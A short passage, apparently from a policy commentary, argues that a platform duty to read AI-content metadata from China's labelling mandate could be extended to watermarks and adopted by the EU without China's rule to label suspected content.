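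The platforms' duty to read metadata looks like the easiest part of China's mandate to copy elsewhere, because it doesn't depend on real-name registration or restricted access to foreign websites. If it also covered watermarks, a similar duty would make platforms answerable for the marks they missed in the September 2026 upload test. The EU could adopt it without China's requirement to label suspected content, which causes human work to be labelled as AI.
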